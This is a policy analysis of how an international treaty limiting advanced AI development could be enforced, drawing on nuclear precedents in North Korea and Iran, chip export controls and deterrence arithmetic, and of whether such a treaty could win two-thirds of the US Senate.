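| Finding of a breach | The agency's board | Any member, if the board needs consensus; otherwise only a majority | May reveal how spies or informants learned of it |
| Deadline to correct | The same board | The same members; the violator can also stall | Time, during which the project may continue |
| Loss of chips or cloud services | Governments of the supplying countries | Any major supplier that keeps selling | Lost sales, retaliation, a stronger foreign chip industry |
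| Trade sanctions | Each government for itself | Nobody, but a large trading partner can undercut them | Higher prices and retaliation |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | The board refers; the Council decides on sanctions | The US, China, Russia, France or the UK, by veto | Diplomatic effort, and embarrassment if it fails |
| Countermeasures by other parties | Each injured country | Nobody | The restraint that the treaty was meant to secure |

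A board that votes by majority can find against a country that has powerful allies, as the IAEA's board has done with Iran despite Russian and Chinese opposition. MIRI's draft treaty instead requires its council to decide by consensus.

The Security Council is least useful against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each could veto sanctions against itself. Binding sanctions need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Council could punish a smaller country, but only if neither the United States nor China wanted to protect it.

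A country can take countermeasures without anyone's permission. If China secretly exceeded a limit on training, the United States could stop observing the limit too. This would probably be the main penalty between two countries of similar strength, and the threat is believable because carrying it out requires so little coordination. But doing so would also restart the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent, so the threat gives a government good reason to comply if it fears such a race, but not if it expects to win.

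### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a government gains G by cheating undetected, and loses L if inspectors detect the cheating, which happens with probability p. Cheating does not pay on average when

pL > (1 − p)G.

If G is 10, in whatever units the government uses to compare gains and losses, the penalty must exceed these values:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 |
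| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5 deters violations as much as quadrupling the penalty. Better detection also allows lighter penalties, which governments are more willing to impose and which do less damage if the accusation is wrong.

In the simpler model, punishment always follows detection. Suppose instead that it follows with probability q, and that a government that escapes punishment keeps its gain. The condition becomes pqL > (1 − pq)G. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, the penalty must exceed about 12. If vetoes usually protect violators, so that q is only 0.2, the penalty must exceed about 46, even though inspectors still detect nine breaches in ten. That is more than the simpler model requires when inspectors detect one breach in five.

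The model fails if cheating brings a decisive lead. A government with AI far beyond anyone else's might be able to ignore sanctions or defeat an attack, so the penalty L would collapse once the project succeeded. Deterrence would then depend on the chance that others detect the project and stop it in time. If inspectors had a 90% chance of discovering it eventually but only a 20% chance of doing so early enough, the penalty needed would be 40, not 1.1, and a penalty imposed after the project had finished would not help.

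Suppose inspectors notice a prohibited 100-day training run on day 40. If they take 20 days to confirm it and the violator has 30 days to respond, other governments can act on day 90. Refusing to sell the violator new chips would not stop a run on chips it already has. Detecting the violation earlier, when the government was buying chips or connecting power, would leave far more time to act. Early warning therefore matters more than severe punishment, at least for anyone who thinks a decisive lead is possible. Those who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, can rely more on later penalties.

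### North Korea

The Program for Public Consultation's report on the survey compared the proposed organisation to the IAEA. The IAEA can withdraw its technical help from a country, but it leaves sanctions to governments and the Security Council.

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples showing that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

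Negotiation worked better for a while. In June 1993, after talks with American officials, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it had left the treaty. The IAEA referred the matter to the Council the next month, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

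Inspectors warned about North Korea's nuclear program more than a decade before it had the bomb, and governments used some of that time to secure an eight-year freeze. They imposed heavy sanctions only after North Korea had the bomb, and the sanctions have not made it give the bomb up. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains disputed. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), not all states have recognised it, and some analysts think North Korea is keeping the option of rejoining as a bargaining chip.

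### Iran

The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had been investigating since 2018. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, then voted to report it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That was 454 days after the non-compliance finding, enough time for four 100-day training runs, one after another.

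UN sanctions on Iran had already returned by another route, the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement that had lifted them. If a member of the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a violator's ally could not use its own veto to stop the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, and the sanctions, including an asset freeze and a ban on arms deals, returned on 27 September 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

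Powerful governments can decline to apply a penalty even when it takes effect automatically and cannot be vetoed. Russia and China reject the legality of the snapback, which has weakened it in practice. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and no panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American proposal to extend the experts' mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

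Military strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran responded by shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before June 2025, inspectors had worked in the country almost daily. By November 2026, the IAEA could no longer locate or verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The article also notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks.

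The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* describes the effect at one site. Inspectors had planned to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

Compliance had not protected Iran from sanctions either. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A government has little reason to comply if it expects to be penalized whether it complies or cheats.

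### How far the nuclear cases resemble AI

Iran and North Korea are much weaker than the countries that tried to restrain them. AI would be harder to police in this respect, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which could retaliate against any enforcer and veto UN sanctions.

A treaty's enforcers would also have less time to act. North Korea's first nuclear test came more than 13 years after the first suspicious samples, whereas a training run may take only months. Some treaty supporters fear that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone or would escape its owner's control, whereas North Korea's bomb did not let it dominate countries that already had nuclear weapons or powerful allies.

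Restricting supplies might work better on AI than it did on nuclear weapons, because AI developers need a continuing supply of newer chips to stay at the frontier, while enriched uranium remains useful for a bomb without new imports. Bombing a data centre would be a poor remedy once training is complete, since the model would survive if anyone had kept a copy.

### Chip supply as leverage

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the governments of the countries where those companies operate could deny the chips to countries that don't comply with a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which non-members would lose access to the best chips until they complied. The paper also identifies other bottlenecks in the supply chain, including wafers, chip-design software and advanced optics.

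Cutting off a country's chip supply works slowly if the country already has chips. If it had 100,000 and 5% failed each year, about 77,000 would still work after five years. They would fall behind newer chips, but the government could still use them for a secret project. Providers can withdraw cloud services faster, because they can close a customer's account without retrieving any hardware.

American export controls offer some evidence of how this leverage works. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. There are also signs of smuggling.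 The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, though such patterns would not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented abroad.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department also began reviewing export license applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). By 11 May officials had approved exports or transfers of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to companies linked to China, according to a congressional committee's findings reported in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). That is about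 30 times as many chips as a secret 29,000-chip project would need.

Many of the H200 chips the US approved for sale to China never reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing held them back. Around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland in November, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). China restricts these imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, The Straits Times reports. But a threat to withhold chips is weaker against a government that already restricts their import. Trump made a similar point on 20 November, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to NPR.

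The Commerce Department's restrictions on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to

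12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

The limit is low enough to cover many projects that satellites would miss. But it depends on exporters knowing who will use the chips, and it is too new to judge.

These controls complicate any treaty because Washington cannot threaten to take away chips that it already withholds. To gain leverage over China's conduct, it would probably have to sell China more chips first, with inspections, and make continued supply depend on compliance. Opponents would object that China could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Scher and Thiergart likewise think it would be difficult to design shared export controls that still worked after a member decided to break the agreement.

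China can also apply economic pressure. In September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend export restrictions to foreign companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. It then suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earths, minerals that many industries need. The American suspension runs until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Separately, China has paused until 27 January its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

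Although this is a trade bargain rather than treaty enforcement, it shows that the United States will give up an export control when the other side can hurt American industry. China could use the same leverage to help hold the United States to a treaty. A chip embargo against the United States is hard to imagine because American companies design most leading AI chips, but losing Chinese minerals would hurt American industry.

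Engineers could extend the leverage to chips that buyers already own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips that stop working unless they periodically receive a coded permission. If each permission lasted 30 days, a violator's chips would stop within a month of the last renewal, unless someone had broken the mechanism. The main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many countries would refuse to let someone else shut down their chips. Sharing control would not remove the problem. If Washington and Beijing had to agree to withhold permission, each would have a veto, but if either could act alone, it could disable much of the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis.

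### Withdrawal and countries outside the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, which is shorter than a 100-day training run. An AI treaty could require a year's notice, as MIRI's draft does. Notice helps only if inspections continue until the last day. Negotiators could also have chip deliveries stop automatically when a government announces its departure.

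A treaty could specify that a country remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, and that chips it received under the treaty stay under inspection after it leaves. The other members would still have to enforce these terms. Harsh terms for leaving might also discourage countries from joining, particularly the United States, where opponents already object to the loss of sovereignty.

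A treaty cannot legally bind countries that never join, but its members can limit what they sell to those countries. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member state eventually joined. The protocol also paid poorer countries to phase out the chemicals, so trade pressure was not the only reason countries joined.

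The United States already pressures third countries over chips. Its November rule requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Legal 500 reports that officials may also consider import restrictions or tougher export terms for countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure could work on a country that hosts data centres but makes no advanced chips. It would have much less effect on China, so a treaty without China would resemble the present export controls with more countries taking part.

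### What would make enforcement credible

A written timetable would be the clearest sign that a treaty could be enforced. Confirming a breach, answering the accusation and suspending access to chips or cloud services should together take much less time than finishing a prohibited project. Governments could test the timetable by jointly simulating a breach.

Penalties should start automatically and stop only when members agree that the violator has complied. The snapback of sanctions on Iran shows that diplomats can write such a rule, but also that governments need to agree beforehand on who will administer it. Members would have to pass domestic laws so that chipmakers and cloud companies could act at once. The American law would also have to apply if the United States itself were found in violation.

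Enforcing countries also need to be able to withstand the economic harm of enforcement. American stockpiles of rare earths, or new mines and refineries outside China, would make a threat to penalize China more believable. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule expires in January 2027, which will be a modest test. If the United States trades the rule away again, China will have more reason to think it can bargain over an AI penalty too.

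The most persuasive evidence of whether a treaty could be enforced would come from how members responded to a small breach, such as an undeclared cluster of a few hundred chips. If the violator lost access to new chips within weeks and regained it after admitting inspectors, other governments could expect the same treatment. They could expect similar leniency if members overlooked the breach to protect a trade deal.

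## Whether public support would carry a treaty through the Senate

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty would need 67 votes, including at least 11 from Republicans, in the Senate that takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44 after the election of 3 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. Republican absences would lower it. If three Republicans did not vote, 65 votes would be enough, and nine would have to come from Republicans.

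In the outgoing Senate, with 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, treaty supporters would have needed 20 Republicans. The election lowered that number, but it also removed a likely ally, Susan Collins of Maine. According to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026), she had been the only Republican senator from a state that Kamala Harris carried in 2024. Democrats won her seat, and every Republican in the new Senate will represent a state that voted for Donald Trump.

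If senators divided as their parties' voters did in the 2024 Maryland survey, a treaty would pass easily, with

0.71 × 44 + 0.836 × 56 = 78 votes.

If senators divided like their voters, the Fox poll's figures of about 40% and 60% would give the treaty only 51 votes. Senators have not divided that way on past treaties, though.

### Three earlier treaties

| Treaty | Public support | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
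|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, October 1999 | 82%, including about 80% of Republicans and slightly more Democrats | 48–51, rejected | 4 |
| New START, December 2010 | 73%, with Democrats more favourable than Republicans | 71–26, approved | 13 |
| Disabilities Convention, December 2012 | No well-known poll by party before the vote | 61–38, rejected | 8 |

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its poll figures come from a June 1999 survey by the Mellman Group, a Democratic firm, and Wirthlin Worldwide, a Republican one. Four of the 54 Republican senators voted for the treaty. About 43 would have done so if they had supported it at the same rate as Republicans in the survey.

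Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona quietly lined up more than the 34 votes needed to block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty while Democrats were still demanding hearings. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then agreed to hold a vote within days. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone it, but a few conservatives refused to allow a delay. Opponents argued that monitors might miss very small explosions and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons. Senators who doubted that an AI treaty could be verified would have a similar but stronger argument, because no instrument detects computing the way a seismometer detects explosions.

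New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, is the most encouraging precedent for treaty supporters. A CNN poll in November 2010 found 73% in favour of ratification. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, so the votes of 13 Republicans were more than enough. Thirteen would also be enough in 2027. Support from the military's leaders and five Republican former secretaries of state made it politically easier for those Republicans to vote yes, and Barack Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. New START also replaced an expired treaty of a familiar kind. Only two of the 13 Republicans, Collins and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, were still senators at the time of the 2026 election.

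The Disabilities Convention failed by five votes even though it would have required very little of the United States. Its drafters had drawn on American disability law, the Obama administration said that no American law would have to change, and Bob Dole, a former Republican leader, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it. Home-schooling groups argued that a UN committee might overrule parents, and large numbers of their members called senators. Thirty-six Republicans had also pledged to oppose any treaty brought up in the session after the election. The sovereignty objection would have more substance against an AI treaty, because an AI agency would send inspectors into American companies, while the UN committee could only make recommendations.

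The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how much a party leader can affect a treaty vote. In April 1997 Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, endorsed it after Bill Clinton made written promises about how he would apply it, and 29 Republicans joined all 45 Democrats in voting for it. Two and a half years later, Clinton was still president but Lott opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and four Republicans voted for it. The treaties differed, and a Republican president had signed the chemical weapons treaty, so Lott's position was probably only part of the reason for the drop in Republican votes.

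### Why a majority may not count for much

A senator cares about how many voters would change their vote over a treaty, which polls of support do not measure. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a Republican primary and divide as Republicans did in the 2024 Maryland survey. If 1% of the treaty's supporters and 5% of its opponents would vote on the treaty alone, a senator who backs it gains 710 votes and loses 1,440. The 1% and 5% are invented, but home-schoolers were a similarly intense minority in 2012, and disability groups could not match their pressure on Republican senators.

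In the early 1980s, polls regularly found that about seven in ten Americans favoured a mutual halt to building nuclear weapons, the goal of the nuclear freeze campaign. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate set it aside, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states the next year. The campaign may still have encouraged him to negotiate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign modelled on the freeze, with a budget of at least a million dollars, to halt all development of the most advanced AI.

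### How party leaders move opinion

Most people know little about foreign policy, so they often use the position of a politician they trust as a shortcut. In Washington Post–ABC polls, for example, 22% of Republicans supported missile strikes in Syria when Obama proposed them in 2013, while 86% supported the strikes Trump had already ordered in 2017. Democratic support hardly changed (38% and 37%). The two operations were different, and people tend to rally behind a strike that has already happened, so Trump's position cannot account for the whole 64-point difference.

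Experiments can better isolate the leader's effect. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) asked Americans about ten policies, mostly domestic, on which Trump had at different times supported both liberal and conservative positions. They randomly told some respondents that Trump supported the liberal position, some that he supported the conservative one, and some nothing about him. Hearing that Trump supported the liberal position raised Republican support for it by roughly 15 points. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics changed their answers the most.

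A leader's endorsement can also reduce support in the other party. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson tested endorsements by Obama, John McCain and George W. Bush on immigration and housing policy. People became less supportive of a policy when the other party's leader endorsed it, while their own leader's endorsement had little effect. This suggests that a treaty known mainly as Bernie Sanders's idea could lose Republican support before Trump said anything about it.

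*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders, 2017) compared the effects of endorsements across a range of international issues. People listened mostly to their own side on issues where the parties were already polarised, but on less polarised issues the same message could move both parties in the same direction.

The parties do not yet seem to have settled positions on AI. The reporter Clara Ence Morse said in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that the debate "hasn't quite developed a Republican Party line and a Democratic Party line yet". The 71% of Republicans who favoured the treaty in 2024 had heard arguments about it but no party leader's opinion. If a statement by Trump against the treaty lowered Republican support by 15 points, it would fall from 71% to 56%, or from the 78% measured in 2026 to 63%. The 56% is close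 to the 60% of Republicans who rated the treaty above "just tolerable" in 2024, and these supporters should be the least likely to change their minds.

That estimate could be too low, because respondents in an experiment read a leader's view once, while a real campaign repeats it for months. It could also be too high, because Trump's opposition to global AI regulation is already public and some Republicans may have taken it into account by 2026. If Trump instead negotiated an agreement with Xi Jinping himself, Republican support might rise, and Republican senators would find it much harder to call the agreement a surrender.

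Other research suggests that voters judge policy more independently. *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, by Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff (2017), reports five survey experiments in which people learned what political leaders or ordinary people like themselves thought about a foreign policy question. Their peers' views moved them at least as much as leaders' views did, and their general values also shaped their answers. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, by John Bullock (2011), describes experiments in which people read articles about changes to a state health programme, with variations in both the contents of the plan and which party supported it. When people had enough detail about the plan, its contents usually affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did.

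The Maryland voters had read a briefing, which put them in much the same position as Bullock's readers. His result supports the view that the 71% reflects real preferences, but it doesn't show whether those preferences would survive a campaign during a real Senate debate, when few people would have read a briefing.

Trump has backed data centres, yet most Republican voters opposed having one built in their own community, according to exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). So Republicans can reject Trump's position on AI when they expect it to affect their electricity bills, but a treaty gives them no such local reason to disagree with him.

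### Where Congress stands

The most ambitious proposal is the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. A majority of likely voters in both parties supported this ban and pause in September. The House version defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

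The bill's international provision would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This would set a goal without creating a treaty. The summary includes no mention of inspectors, a deadline or draft text. Presidents of both parties regard negotiation as their own responsibility. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee, and it lapses on 3 January unless members reintroduce it in the new Congress.

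In September, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty, citing Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, as Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports. That spring, Responsible Statecraft had described him as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk. By 24 September, 17 Democratic senators had written to Trump asking him to seek an AI safety agreement with China that included common rules for testing, and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

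No senator appears to have introduced a resolution calling for an AI agreement. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 490* (2025) instead affirms the importance of American "dominance" in AI. Its sponsors were Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Tom Cotton and David McCormick. Another bipartisan resolution, which the Office of Sen. Coons (2026) publicised before Trump's trip to Beijing, called for keeping the U.S. lead in AI and warned against giving too much away in negotiations. Supporters of a treaty therefore cannot count on all 56 Democrats. If five of them put American dominance first, the number of Republicans needed rises to 16.

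Several Republican senators support limits at home:

- Josh Hawley of Missouri joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports. He has also opened an investigation of OpenAI.
- Ted Cruz of Texas called the dangers "scary stuff" and hoped to make progress on a bill Klobuchar is writing, which would have developers test their models with government experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.
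- Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has introduced a bill to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking, and was due to speak at the same event as Sanders in September.

None of the three appears to have endorsed an international agreement. Hawley and Cruz could support strict domestic rules and still vote against foreign inspectors, and many Republicans in the Fox poll would presumably take the same position.

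House Speaker Mike Johnson, one of the opponents, warned in September that rushing to regulate AI would "lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The House would have to pass any laws needed to carry out a treaty. Senate Democrats' choice of leader also did little to help treaty supporters. On 1 December they re-elected Chuck Schumer over Chris Van Hollen, who had called for urgent talks with China on AI safety.

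Both parties are more willing to act against China than to cooperate with it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan effort to tighten chip export controls through the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese buyers from purchasing top-end chips or renting time on them abroad. If Congress passed it, a president could not offer those chips in exchange for inspections unless Congress first changed the law.

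The Senate can still assemble large majorities on AI-related questions. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Only 47 senators sat with the Democrats, so at least 26 Republicans must have voted for it. But the bill would also speed up construction, which many Republicans wanted anyway.

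### Whether AI affected votes in November

AI probably affected some votes, mainly through data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other accounts say the question covered both AI and data centres, so the 56% total does not show how many voters were thinking of dangerous AI systems.

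Voters in 10 states also decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and sided against the industry in all but one (*How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, The Free Press Journal). Democrats attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio over tax breaks for data centres, and he lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political committees favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Their difficulty may make senators less afraid of offending the industry.

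However, exit polls ask people to explain their own votes, and someone who had already chosen a candidate can easily agree that one more issue mattered. Voters' top concerns included the cost of living and government corruption, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). The CBS exit polls found that most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican. No exit poll appears to have asked about an AI treaty, and the election gives little reason to think anyone lost a seat for opposing one.

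Some Republican politicians changed position under pressure. Texas governor Greg Abbott had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but he later announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres, and still lost. His reversal suggests that Republican leaders will defy Trump's line on AI if they think their voters care enough.

### Routes that need fewer votes

A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses to approve an agreement as an ordinary law, or by acting alone.

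| Route | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 |
| Approval by law under the usual rules | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 |
| Approval by law with debate limited in advance | A majority | 0 |
| President acting alone | None | 0 |

The second and third routes also need a majority in the House, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats. Congress has limited debate in advance for trade deals, but doing the same for AI would normally take 60 Senate votes, unless the majority changed the rules. Arms control provides a precedent for approval by law, since Congress approved the first American–Soviet limits on long-range missile launchers by joint resolution in 1972.

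The president could agree on his own to exchange test results or report incidents, but under a 1961 law he needs a treaty or further legislation to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or weapons. It is unclear whether a limit on training AI models would count as one of these. He would also need Congress to fund an agency and give its inspectors access to companies.

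A later president could leave an agreement made by any of these routes fairly easily, even one the Senate had approved. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each without a Senate vote. The routes differ mainly in their effect on domestic law. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, but a statute requiring American developers to accept inspections remains in force until Congress repeals it. Four Republican votes for such a statute might therefore protect the rules at home better than 11 votes for a treaty without one.

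Congress can also try to block withdrawal. In December 2023 it prohibited the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Supporters could write the same condition into a law approving an AI agreement, though no court has ruled on whether such a condition binds the president.

### What would show that support is turning into votes

An early sign of Senate support would be a resolution, with Republican sponsors, calling for an AI agreement with inspections. It would have no legal force, but it would put senators on record, and a vote on it would be even more informative. If 60 senators supported it, passing an agreement as ordinary legislation would look possible. If 67 did, a treaty would be plausible, though some would probably withdraw their support once opponents had a specific text to attack.

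Pollsters could repeat the Maryland question in solidly Republican states and tell a random half of respondents that Trump opposes the treaty. They could also ask all respondents whether they would vote against a senator they otherwise liked over the issue. If Republican support stayed above 60% among those told of Trump's opposition, and as many supporters as opponents said they would change their vote, senators would have less reason to fear voting for the treaty.

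Showing senators such results might win votes. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. A tax rebate involves far less party pressure than a treaty with China, so the effect in the Senate would probably be smaller.

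The 2028 primaries will be a harder test of whether Republican senators can support a treaty and keep their seats. If one endorses an agreement with inspections and comfortably beats a challenger who attacks it as foreign control, colleagues from similar states will have evidence that they can safely vote for a treaty too.
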